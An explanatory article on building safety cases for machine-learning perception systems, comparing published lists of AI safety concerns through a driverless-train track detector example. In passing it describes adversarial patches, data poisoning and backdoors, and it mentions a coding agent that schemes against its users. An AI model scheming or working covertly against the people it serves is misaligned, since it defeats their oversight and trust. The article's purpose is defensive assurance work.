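# Listing AI-specific safety concerns and using the list to argue that a machine-learning system is safe

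## What an AI safety concern is and why safety cases list them

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers have long written them for trains, cars and industrial electronics, and auditors read them to judge whether the engineers have done enough. An AI safety concern is an underlying, AI-specific issue that may make a system less safe, such as training images with wrong labels, or a vision model that works in sunshine but fails in fog.

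Since about 2020, safety engineers, many of them at the German companies Bosch and Siemens, have published lists of these concerns and proposed building part of the safety case around them. For each concern, the developers show what they did about it and give evidence that it worked. Engineers resort to this indirect argument because the usual one relies on people having written the software, and nobody writes the parameters of a machine-learning model.

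### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case only has to show that a system is acceptably safe, because no train or car is free of risk. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for road vehicles that depend on sensors and complex algorithms, defines its aim as the absence of unreasonable risk (ISO, 2022). In one example from the standard, a manufacturer uses traffic statistics to derive a reasonable accident rate, expressed as one accident per a given number of kilometres.

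Authors commonly draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains. The club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim. GSN gives each part of the argument a box. A "goal" is a claim, and the top goal is about the whole system. A "strategy" explains how the author splits a goal into sub-goals. "Solutions", at the bottom, refer to the evidence; Adelard, which sells a tool for drawing these diagrams, gives a hardware reliability report as an example. Other boxes hold the context in which a claim applies, the reasons for choosing a strategy, and the assumptions, which are claims that the argument uses but does not support.

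Suppose the top goal is that a driverless train is acceptably safe on a certain regional line. The author puts the line, its speed limits and its weather in a context box. The author might then split the goal by hazard (a potential source of harm at the level of the whole system), so that one sub-goal is that the train brakes in time for a person on the track. No single document could support that sub-goal, so the author splits it further by component, until one sub-goal is that the camera software marks the track correctly in rain. A test report goes beneath this sub-goal as the solution. The author might list a clean camera lens as an assumption.

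A safety argument can also start from the existing evidence and work upwards, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* covers both directions. Working upwards makes it tempting to settle for whatever claim the evidence supports. The notation doesn't prevent this or any other bad inference, but it lets a reviewer identify exactly where a sub-goal fails to support the goal above it.

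### Why conventional assurance does not carry over

In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise it. A neural network has no lines of code that implement individual requirements. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the example data. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, point out that developers do not specify these parameters directly and that the resulting models are often too complex for people to follow.

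It is also hard to know where to look for a network's weaknesses. People expect low sun, rain or a half-hidden pedestrian to make a scene difficult, but a network works on pixel values. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) warn that the causes of its failures may not be intuitive for humans. This makes methods such as fault tree analysis, in which an engineer traces a failure back through its possible causes, difficult and sometimes infeasible.

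The requirements are also hard to get right. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a "semantic gap" between the functionality people intend and the functionality they manage to specify. It attributes the gap to the complexity of the environment and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Its example is city driving. Nobody can describe urban traffic completely, and the traffic changes as new kinds of vehicle appear and as people get used to automated ones. Because there is no driver to take over, the specification also has to cover what the car should do in every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

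Machine learning can produce a pedestrian detector without anyone having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Burton and colleagues think this leaves developers with the problem of showing that the learned behaviour is what they intended. For example, a network might give a region of one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian, then rate the same object 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign in the next frame, which looks the same to a human.

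There are two gaps to worry about, one between people's intentions and the specification and another between the specification and what the model does, and closing one leaves the other open. Neither gap is wholly new. Burton and colleagues accept that matching a specification to people's intentions is already a general problem with complex systems, and they describe ways to reduce it, such as confining automated cars to certain stretches of motorway in limited weather. These restrictions make the car less useful. Testing alone won't solve the problem either, because a statistically convincing test would need an impractically large number of samples.

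A neural network can miss a pedestrian even when the hardware and supporting code work correctly. Existing safety standards mostly address a different kind of failure. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as designed. ISO wrote ISO 21448 for failures like the missed pedestrian.

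### From concern to hazardous behaviour

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) adds AI safety concerns to the start of the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448. It illustrates the whole chain with a car approaching a junction with a stop sign.

The concern is that deep networks are brittle, meaning that small changes in the input can make the output wrong. The car's sign detector therefore has a functional insufficiency, a weakness built into a component that is otherwise free of faults. Certain visual patterns will make it miss a sign. The weakness may have no effect for years, until a triggering condition, a circumstance in operation, activates it. In the example, the triggering condition is an adversarial patch, a pattern that someone has designed to mislead the network and placed in the scene. The detector then misses the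 stop sign, and this wrong output is the output insufficiency. If nothing else in the car compensates, the car drives into the junction, which is hazardous behaviour.

In ISO's model, a hazard leads to harm only if it occurs in a situation where it can hurt someone, such as when another car is crossing the junction, and nobody involved brings the situation under control.

(The patch is a slightly awkward choice of trigger, since ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the scope of the standard and a patch like this is arguably an attack. Snow stuck to the sign would illustrate the same chain.)

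A safety concern does not always lead to a hazard. Abrecht and colleagues describe a car that meets a new road sign, which requires it to stop and resembles nothing in the training data. The concern is the gap in the training data, and the output insufficiency is the failure to recognise the sign correctly. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires the car to stop, the car still stops and no hazard follows, even though the concern is real and the output is wrong. On their account, a concern raises the likelihood of wrong outputs and thereby of hazardous behaviour. In ISO's vocabulary, engineers may call a weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Most of the weaknesses identified from a list of concerns have this status at the start of a project.

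Abrecht and colleagues argue for identifying safety concerns, rather than addressing wrong outputs directly, because the same wrong output can have different origins. A detector that misses stop signs because of adversarial patches may need training on such patches. One that misses them because it has never seen that design of sign may need more varied data, or a monitor that detects unfamiliar input. An engineer who knows only that the detector misses stop signs can't tell which remedy to apply. Abrecht and colleagues also argue that concerns carry over from one project to the next, whereas a mitigation measure, an action that reduces a concern or its effect, usually has to fit a particular system. This is a good reason to keep a shared list, and there is precedent for one. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, take as their model the European machinery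 directive, whose first annex lists hazards for the entire machinery sector.

Willers and colleagues, who introduced the term, allowed for two kinds of concern. Some directly cause a functional insufficiency. Others don't fit on the chain, but make it hard to assess whether the system is safe. For example, if developers test a model on images that closely resemble its training images, they will overestimate its performance, though the model itself is no worse. Abrecht and colleagues define a concern only as the source of a functional insufficiency, but their own list includes a category for problems of analysis and evaluation, which fits the older definition better. Concerns about assessment are at least as troublesome for someone writing a safety case, because they undermine the evidence for everything else.

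### The track detector of a driverless train

The German research project safe.trAIn provides a worked example. According to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), the project aims to make a safety argument for AI-based obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The full system has many components, several of them AI models. In a 2024 case study, Schnitzer and colleagues tried out their Landscape of AI Safety Concerns (LAISC) on one of them, the track detector. LAISC is a method for deriving safety-case evidence from a list of concerns.

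The track detector takes a camera image and returns a mask of the same size, in which each pixel is 1 if it shows the track and 0 otherwise. Computer-vision researchers call this binary semantic segmentation. Errors in the mask can endanger people because a train can't steer, and whether an obstacle matters depends on which track it is on. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, identifies this need to associate obstacles with tracks as a difference from road vehicles. The train doesn't need to brake for a person waiting on the platform. If the mask leaves out the stretch of track where someone is standing, the train may treat that person the same way and fail to brake.

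Other rail systems depend even more on the track image. In *RailSafeNet*, Valach and Gruber (2025) built a warning system for tram drivers that finds the rails and nearby objects in ordinary video, then estimates the danger by comparing distances in the image with the standard rail gauge of 1,435 mm. In such a design, an error in locating the rails could also distort the distances.

To score a mask, Schnitzer and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and the true track regions divided by their combined area:

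$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels that the model marks as track and $T$ the set that really shows track. Take an invented image of 100 pixels, of which 20 show track. The model marks 20 pixels and gets 15 of them right. The overlap is 15, the combined area is 20 + 20 − 15 = 25, and the IoU is 15/25 = 0.6. The average over a whole data set is the mean IoU, or mIoU.

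Counting correct pixels would make the model look better, because it gets 90 of the 100 right. A model that never marked any track would still get 80 right, even though its IoU would be 0.

Schnitzer and colleagues reject precision (the share of marked pixels that are right) and recall (the share of true pixels that the model finds), arguing that they would have to be calculated separately for each pixel. This isn't very convincing, because one can pool the pixels of an image, and here both come to 0.75. The better argument for IoU is that it penalises both kinds of error in a single number, but that number doesn't show which kind a model makes. A second model that marks only 12 pixels, all of them correct, also scores 12/20 = 0.6, yet it misses 8 pixels of track where the first model missed 5. Missing track could stop the train from braking for a person, while marking too much track is more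 likely to make it brake unnecessarily.

### Absent concerns, tolerable concerns and absent hazards

The terminology in this field is inconsistent, which can cause misunderstandings. Schnitzer and colleagues wrote of "AI hazards" in 2023 and "AI safety concerns" in 2024, and *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-specific risk sources". The terms differ slightly in scope, since the 2023 list was also meant to cover unfairness, for instance in software that screens job applicants. "AI hazard" is confusing because safety engineers already use "hazard" for the dangerous situation that a concern can lead to. Mislabelled images, for example, are a concern that can lead to the hazard of a train not braking for a person on the track. Someone who reads that a project has dealt with all its "AI hazards" could easily take this to mean that the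 train will brake.

It is easy to confuse three claims: that a concern is absent, that developers have reduced it to a tolerable level, and that a hazard is absent. In 2023, Schnitzer and colleagues aimed to reduce concerns to a tolerable level, and wanted developers to be warned when that was not possible. In 2024, Schnitzer and colleagues wrote of demonstrating the absence of concerns, but most of their requirements are thresholds for a metric, so "absent" usually means that the model has met the threshold.

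Suppose the developers of the track detector require an mIoU of at least 0.85 on foggy images and measure 0.88. (Both figures are invented; the published case study leaves its thresholds open.) If someone can justify the 0.85, the result supports the claim that lack of robustness is at a tolerable level, but not that it is absent, because the model may well still do worse in fog than in clear weather. We can conclude very little about the hazard from this result. A mean of 0.88 leaves room for a few images in which the model misses the track completely, and the train might also fail to brake for a reason unrelated to fog or AI. Conversely, a detector that is useless in fog creates no hazard on a train that the operator never runs in fog.

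Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge in 2024 that their method doesn't estimate the probability that the system causes harm, and that it supplies only one part of a complete safety case. The more modest wording of 2023 seems to better describe what such evidence can establish. The top goal of a safety case allows a hazard to remain as long as the risk from it is acceptable, and risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. To judge that risk from a score in fog, the developers would also have to know how often the train meets fog, how often a bad mask coincides with a person on the line, and how often the other sensors miss that person as well.

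## Choosing and combining published lists of concerns

Engineers building part of a safety case around AI safety concerns can start from a published list. Three are detailed enough to work from: a list of 9 concerns published by Bosch engineers in 2020, a revised Bosch list of 14 from 2024, and a list of 24 from a group at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, published in 2023. The lists overlap a good deal, but they were written with different systems in mind and sort their entries differently, so the choice of list affects which concerns a team looks for.

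### How the three main lists came about

Willers and colleagues wrote their nine concerns for deep neural networks in the perception software of cars, such as a network that detects pedestrians for an automated emergency brake. Their reasoning starts from supervised learning, where developers want the network to learn the relationship between camera images and the right answers everywhere the car will drive, but can give it only a finite set of labelled examples. The network makes errors wherever its learned approximation of that relationship is poor.

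Five of the nine concerns are about the training and test data. The data may approximate the real world poorly, the world may change after training, rare critical situations may be missing, the labels may be bad, and the test data may be too similar to the training data. The other four are about the network and how developers judge it: its behaviour is hard to understand, its confidence values are unreliable, small changes in the input can disrupt it (brittleness), and the usual metrics don't account enough for safety.

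Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2020 list, revised it after discussions with safety experts and feedback from engineers. They also stated its scope more exactly. The fourteen concerns apply to perception networks that learn from labelled data, keep no memory of earlier inputs and make "dense" predictions, such as a class for every pixel. The authors assume that the sensors and the intended use stay fixed. They sort the concerns by where each one mainly comes from:

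- **Open-world context:** nobody can fully specify the operational design domain (ODD, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work), no data set fully covers it, and it changes over time.
- **Data and data set preparation:** information leaks between training and test data, labels are poor, the data are biased, or there is a "domain mismatch", meaning that the development data differ from the operational data because of how someone captured or processed them.
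- **Network characteristics:** choices made while building the model have side effects, uncertainty is hard to quantify, and the network is brittle and incomprehensible.
- **Analysis and evaluation:** what people intend, specify and implement may not match, the evaluation may ignore safety, and nobody knows what the network will predict in rare cases.

The categories are meant to help an organisation pass each concern to the right team. Abrecht and colleagues regard only the two middle categories as specific to deep learning. The other two, which contain six of the fourteen concerns, apply to any component of an automated vehicle, so a company may already have people and procedures for them.

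In 2023, Schnitzer and colleagues set out to make a list that would serve any AI application. They drew on literature from several sectors and from work on safety, ethics and security, and they give at least one reference for each of their 24 "AI hazards". But they consolidated the list around a single industrial case, a neural network that uses voltage and current measurements to detect a type of ground fault in power grids. Such faults can start wildfires and are hard even for specialists to spot. They call the list initial and say that it mainly covers problems of deep networks. To try out their method, they interviewed the project's lead data scientist and a domain expert for four hours in total, which is fairly weak evidence that the list works in practice.

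### Sorting concerns by stage, mode and level

Schnitzer and colleagues tag each of the 24 entries on three axes, which help a team decide when and how to deal with a concern and who should do it.

The first axis is the stage of the life cycle: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance. An entry can belong to several stages.

The second axis is the "mode". Technical concerns, such as overfitting (a model adapting too closely to its training data), have metrics and remedies that software can sometimes apply automatically. Socio-technical concerns, such as discriminatory bias in the data, may also have metrics, but people have to judge which ones fit the social setting. Procedural concerns come from what developers do, such as choosing an unsuitable type of model. Bad decisions are hard to quantify, so the evidence might be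 a written justification that a second person has checked.

The third axis, the level, separates the AI system (the software) from the whole application, which includes the hardware and the surroundings. The AI developer is mainly responsible for system-level concerns, while application-level concerns also need domain experts.

For the train's track detector, incorrect labels are a technical, system-level concern that arises during data preparation, and the developers can measure and correct them. An inadequate specification of the ODD is a procedural, application-level concern that arises at every stage except modelling, so railway experts would have to return to it repeatedly.

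Of the list's 24 entries, 11 are tagged technical, 3 socio-technical and 10 procedural. A team that uses the list should therefore expect much of its evidence to be reviewed documents rather than test scores.

Filtering the list by stage, as Schnitzer and colleagues recommend, can miss a concern that matters at more than one stage. They tag incorrect labels only under data preparation, but Abrecht and colleagues point out that developers usually also need labels to evaluate a network, and that bad labels can make it look better or worse than it is. A team that followed the tags strictly wouldn't think about labels again during evaluation.

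### What changed between 2020 and 2024

Abrecht and colleagues published a mapping from the nine original concerns to the fourteen revised ones. Six concerns stayed nearly the same, though some were renamed: distributional shift over time, incomprehensibility, rare cases, brittleness, labelling quality, and the separation of test data from training data, which is now called "leakage in the development cycle". The 2024 description of brittleness also covers predictions that flicker from one video frame to the next, which the 2020 description did not mention.

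Two other concerns were widened. "Unreliable confidence information" became a broader concern about quantifying uncertainty, and the concern about metrics now also covers how developers put together their test sets.

They split the first concern on the old list, "data distribution is not a good approximation of real world", into four:

- **Limited specifiability of the ODD.** An engineer can write down "fog" or "junction", but can't describe everything that affects the pixels of an image.
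- **Insufficient coverage.** Conditions that do matter may hardly occur in the data, because some are rare and any data set is finite.
- **Susceptibility to biases.** The data over-represent some things and under-represent others, partly because of decisions that the developers made. Adding images of a neglected case may also change how the network performs on other cases.
- **Domain mismatch.** The images may come from a different camera, a different region or a simulator.

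The 2020 text already covered most of this, mentioning bias and varying sensor positions under the single heading. The split shows that a data set can be fine in one of these respects and poor in another. Suppose, as an invented example, that the developers of the track detector use a camera on a test vehicle to collect images in every kind of weather the specification lists, and the operator then mounts a different camera at a different height on the real train. Coverage of the weather is good, but there is a domain mismatch, and collecting more images of rain and snow with the old camera would do little to fix the mismatch. Under the old heading, someone could have pointed to a complete table of weather conditions and considered the matter closed. Responsibility for the four concerns is also split between different people. Two are in the open-world category, where the problem is the world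 itself, and two are in data preparation, where the developers have more control.

The revised list adds two concerns. The first is "idiosyncrasies of the model building process". The 2020 list had treated the training process as a black box. The second is that a standard loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, does not weight mistakes by how dangerous they are. Mistaking a person for road is much worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, and developers who adjust the loss to reflect this need to justify the adjustment and check for side effects.

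The other new concern is a misalignment between intention, specification and implementation. Abrecht and colleagues concede that a list about neural networks could leave intentions and requirements to systems engineering, but they include the concern to emphasise that systems, safety and machine-learning engineers have to work on it together. That seems sensible, since each group could otherwise assume that another was dealing with it.

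### Causes or missing properties

Some authors prefer a much shorter list of properties that neural networks lack. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) names generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. A network that lacks generalisation does worse on data distributed differently from its training data, such as Asian streets after training on European ones. A network that lacks robustness does worse when something disturbs the input, such as dirt or a squashed insect on the lens. Explainability concerns the network's inner workings, while plausibility concerns its output, where an implausible result might be a pedestrian of physically impossible size. Efficiency covers computing time and memory, which affect safety because a car's limited hardware may leave no room for a redundant second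 network.

In *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020) organise the requirements in a safety argument by four "insufficiencies": black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. An earlier list, in *Strategies for Safety Goal Decomposition for Neural Networks* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2019), mixes properties of the network with matters of testing. Its four items are representative test cases, robustness, inner logic and the detection of failures.

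Sämann also co-wrote the 2020 list of four, as did Shervin Raafatnia, who worked on both Bosch lists. They evidently didn't think only one list could be right.

Abrecht and colleagues object that Sämann's five categories describe what networks lack, not what causes these weaknesses. Suppose the track detector does badly on overgrown sidings (another invented case). As with the missed stop signs, "lack of generalisation" correctly describes the failure but doesn't show how to fix it. A list of causes would lead the developers to check whether overgrown track is missing from the data, whether annotators labelled it inconsistently, or whether the images came from the wrong camera.

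The contrast is less clear-cut than Abrecht and colleagues suggest. "Brittleness" and "incomprehensibility" on their own list are very close to "lack of robustness" and "lack of explainability". Sämann and colleagues also cover causes, in a separate scheme with two parts. "Inherited" reasons come from the principles of current AI technology, which they accept as given. "Acquired" reasons come from development, such as how the data or training process is specified, and developers can address them.

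It is not always clear which part a weakness belongs to. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) note that a network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks may come from the way it divides up its input space, and not simply from poor training. Listing properties has an advantage here, because people can list and measure a network's brittleness without knowing its cause.

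Sämann and colleagues also claim that their five categories cover the insufficiencies of neural networks comprehensively. This is easier to claim for five broad categories than for fourteen narrower ones, because a broad category such as lack of generalisation includes almost any failure on new data. Even if the claim is true, a team using the list could still miss particular problems.

Pavlitska and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there is no common taxonomy of these limitations. For their study of safety and security risks in cars, they chose Sämann's five categories because these translate directly into such risks. They thought the properties in ISO/PAS 8800, an ISO document on AI in road vehicles, were too broad for perception, and those in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 were too loosely connected to how networks behave.

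A team can also take entries from both kinds of list. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a set of slides from the car supplier Continental, presents twelve concerns. Nine correspond to the original Bosch list, two (plausibility and efficiency) are from Sämann's list, and the last is an inadequate specification of the ODD.

### Keeping problems apart from remedies

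Abrecht and colleagues list only problems and leave remedies to a separate step. They contrast this with Hendrycks and colleagues' general list of open problems in machine-learning safety, which has four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. These headings mix problems with remedies, since a lack of robustness is a problem while monitoring is a way to deal with problems.

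They separate concerns from measures because one measure can help with several concerns, and one concern can have several possible measures. Combining a camera with other sensors, for example, makes the system less dependent on a brittle network, steadies predictions that flicker over time and helps to quantify uncertainty. If the list had an entry for sensor fusion, it would be unclear which of these three problems it stood for, and a team that had added the sensors might tick it off without checking that all three had improved.

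*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists machine-learning backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger, under "lack of monitoring". That heading draws attention to monitoring, but a team could also fight backdoors by checking the data before training.

The list of 24 is not entirely strict about this either. "Insufficient AI development documentation" is the absence of something developers should do, and the entry on uncertainty partly describes a missing method for reporting confidence. This does little harm in practice, but it makes it harder to say what would go wrong on the train if the team skipped such an entry.

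With separate lists, a team can also match each measure to the concerns it addresses and see which concerns no measure covers. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend this step in LAISC, their 2024 method, to find blind spots.

### General lists and lists for one domain

In LAISC, a team of AI experts, domain experts and safety engineers starts with a published list, then removes and adds entries. The train study starts from the general list of 24 concerns. Some entries matter only under certain conditions. For example, "Problems with synthetic data" is irrelevant if the developers use no synthetic data.

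In their 2023 procedure, Schnitzer and colleagues want the team to document and justify every decision to include or exclude an entry. In the power-grid case, they dropped discriminatory bias because the network received only voltage and current measurements, not data about people. The decision is less straightforward for the track detector. It marks rails and not people, so its developers might also drop the entry, but the developers of the train's obstacle detector could not use the same argument.

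A general list can be so broad that most of it is irrelevant to any particular system. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* includes label noise, AI-assisted coups and the design of biological weapons. Explaining why a safety case for a regional train excludes each irrelevant concern would waste time and might distract reviewers from the decisions that matter.

A domain-specific list avoids most of this work because some of the filtering is already done, but the team may inherit the list's assumptions without noticing. The Bosch lists are about cars, but most of the entries also apply to a train, since the track detector performs the kind of pixel-by-pixel task that Abrecht and colleagues had in mind. If its developers later gave the network a memory of earlier frames to steady the mask, the system would fall outside the stated scope of the 2024 list, and they would have to consider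 what new concerns the memory brings.

Lists from other sectors can show what a perception list leaves out. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, has headings for problems in the interaction between people and AI, and for people wrongly attributing thought and intelligence to software. It warns that operators may have to diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. Neither Bosch list has an entry for this, so a railway planning to have staff supervise its driverless trains remotely would need to add one.

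### Lining up the three lists

The table below matches the two Bosch lists to each other using the mapping by Abrecht and colleagues. Matching the list of 24 to them takes judgement, and a few of the matches are loose. A dash means that a list has no separate entry on the subject.

| Subject | Willers and colleagues, 2020 (9) | Abrecht and colleagues, 2024 (14) | Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023 (24) |
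|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the operating conditions | Data distribution not a good approximation of real world | Limited specifiability of ODD | Inadequate specification of ODD |
| Covering them with data | Same entry | Insufficient coverage of ODD | Insufficient data representation |
| Bias | Same entry | Susceptibility to biases | Discriminative data bias (groups of people only) |
| Development data unlike operational data | Same entry | Domain mismatch | Problems of synthetic data; operational data issues |
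| Change over time | Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Data drift; concept drift |
| Labels | Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Incorrect data labels |
| Separate test data | Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | Inappropriate data splitting |
| Rare cases | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases | Unreliability in corner cases |
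| Sensitivity to small changes | Brittleness | Brittleness | Lack of robustness |
| Confidence | Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Uncertainty concerns |
| Understanding the model | Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | Lack of explainability |
| Metrics | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Inadequate planning of performance requirements |
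| Building the model | – | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | Poor model design choices; over- and underfitting |
| Intention against result | – | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | – |
| Data poisoning | – | – | Data poisoning |
| Other data matters | – | – | Untrustworthy data source; lack of data understanding; harm to users' privacy |
| Hardware | – | – (computing delay is part of evaluation) | Missing hardware requirements |
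| People and process | – | – | Degree of automation; transparency to end users; development documentation |

Data poisoning, in which an attacker slips malicious examples into the training data, appears only in the list of 24. Both Bosch lists include attacks on a finished network, such as adversarial patches, under brittleness. An argument that rules out these attacks doesn't necessarily rule out poisoning, because a poisoner never has to go near the railway. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the feasibility of poisoning a car's training data as high, but rated placing a crafted object or a sticker in the scene as only medium because the attacker has to be physically present. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they give a team that starts from a Bosch list a good reason to add data poisoning.

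The list of 24 has no entry for a mismatch between what people intend and what the model does. Schnitzer and colleagues described this semantic gap as a fundamental challenge in 2024, but still used the list in their case study. The list's entries on the ODD and on performance requirements cover only part of the gap.

None of the three lists has an entry for plausibility. The track detector could produce an implausible mask, such as one with a hole in the middle of the rails or one that shows a stretch of track in the sky. A simple check on the shape of the mask might catch either error. A team could add the entry from Sämann's list with little effort.

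Combining lists produces overlaps. Abrecht and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because a measure that addresses the shared part of two concerns does so for both. Software that detects drift, for example, may help with both domain mismatch and shift over time. They still treat the two as separate concerns, because a change in the world is outside the technical system and beyond the developers' control.

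Overlap between concerns is reasonable when the aim is to find problems, but it needs more care in a safety case. The same drift detector might appear as evidence under four or five concerns, and a reviewer could mistake it for four or five independent pieces of evidence. If the detector failed, the argument would lose all of them together. LAISC puts the concerns into a table with columns for the life-cycle stage, requirement, measure and system component, so the team can filter by measure and see how many concerns depend on the same one.

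## Searching for concerns that no list contains

A safety case built on a list of concerns covers only the concerns on that list, even if the team has combined many published lists. Suppose the developers of the track detector list forty concerns and produce good evidence on each. To conclude that the detector is acceptably safe, they also need the premise that nothing outside the forty could make the train dangerous. None of their evidence supports that premise. In a GSN diagram, it would probably be recorded as an assumption, or it might be left out.

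A team can at best search systematically and describe the search so that a reviewer can judge it. Safety engineers had methods for this before modern machine learning, and researchers have adapted several of them.

### Overlooked concerns and unforeseeable ones

Somebody already knows about most of the concerns a team leaves out. A team whose list omits data poisoning, for example, could learn of it from another list or from a security engineer. Spending more time and consulting a wider range of people will close such gaps.

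Other gaps exist because nobody has thought of the concern yet. Safety engineers call this ontological uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what kinds of things could go wrong, rather than about how often a known failure happens. Any example has to come from the past, after someone has identified the concern. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a deep network misclassify an image. A team listing concerns about image classifiers a few years earlier would probably have missed this through little fault of its own. Published lists now include it, so a team today should be expected to consider it.

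How much a team can foresee also depends on the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a coding agent that schemes, or works covertly against the people using it, with a superintelligence that does not exist yet. The agent's pathways to harm are easier to enumerate. The track detector's should be easier still, because it can only return a mask.

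### Guide words

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), people from several disciplines go through a system part by part. For each part they choose a parameter and combine it with a guide word, a short expression for a deviation. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, where combining the parameter "flow" with the guide word "too much" leads the team to consider what would happen if the valve let too much through. The method comes from the chemical industry of the early 1970s and later spread to fields such as nuclear power and railways. Automated vehicles need some new guide words because the standard ones don't fit their tasks.

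In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They preferred it to other methods because it works for systems that people initially know little about and its guide words prompt ideas.

The researchers began with a model of how information reaches a vision program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off one or more objects and enters a camera, whose electronics turn it into data for the algorithm. They counted anything that causes a loss of information along the way as a hazard. They divided the model into seven "locations" and described these with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. They then added ten guide words for space and time, such as "faster/slower", to the seven standard ones, which include "no", "less" and "part of".

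This gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Several experts (nine, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger) separately wrote down what each combination could mean, what would follow from it and whether that would harm the program's performance. Then they compared notes. At least three of them covered each location, and the work took a year. They ended up with 947 entries, since some combinations have several meanings and others have none.

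The combinations in the following table come from the published checklist. The railway readings are invented.

| Location | Parameter | Guide word | What it could mean for the track detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Low sun overexposes wet rails |
| Medium | Transparency | Less | Fog hides the track beyond a certain distance |
| Objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | Parallel tracks outside a station look alike, and the mask jumps from one to another |
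| Observer | Position | Faster | Motion blur smears the sleepers at full speed |

The entry about regular patterns is more useful than the one about fog, which most people would think of without a guide word. Someone listing bad weather and dirty lenses might never think of regular patterns.

Zendel and colleagues call their entries "visual hazards", but most are triggering conditions in safety-case terminology. The developers still have to work out which concern underlies each one. If the mask jumps between parallel tracks, the training data may contain too few station approaches, or annotators may have disagreed about which track to mark.

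A team can also apply guide words to the development process, which leads to concerns more directly. Combining "labels" with "part of" suggests that annotators may have marked only the nearest stretch of track. Combining "test images" with "as well as" suggests that the test set may also contain near-copies of training images, which is the leakage concern from the 2024 Bosch list. Most of the concerns found this way are already in the published lists, but the team will also find details specific to the project.

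In a HAZOP, analysts imagine ways a system could deviate from what it should do, which is harder when nobody can say exactly what that is. Adelard warns that the lack of specified behaviour, together with opaque decision-making, makes hazard analysis of AI very difficult. This isn't too serious for the track detector, since people can usually agree on which pixels show track, but it is a bigger problem for a system whose job is to "help the user".

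### What the checklist found in test data

Zendel and colleagues checked three popular data sets for testing stereo vision, in which software estimates distances by comparing the images from two cameras. Six experts sorted the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to the task and 106 impossible to decide from the images alone, which left 289. They then looked for at least one example of each remaining entry. KITTI, a set of 194 image pairs from street scenes, contained 76 of the 289, or about a quarter. Two smaller sets of indoor scenes contained 57 and 34. Many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor appeared in none of the three.

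A long checklist is of little use if its entries make no difference to performance, so the researchers outlined the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo programs. The error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, depending on the program and data set. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rates as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. The KITTI results were erratic because more than half of the correct distances were missing from that data set.

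Different analysts read the same entry in the generic checklist in considerably different ways. To fix this, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, agreed on a precise description of what an image must show to satisfy each entry, and merged duplicates. This reduced about 750 generic entries to 117 specific ones. At least two people then examined each of five data sets or families of data sets. They found 48 of the 117 entries in at least one of the five and 50 in none, and set some others aside because the analysts disagreed or the images lacked usable reference data. One of the missing cases was a camera lens with dried mud on it, which a railway would have to expect.

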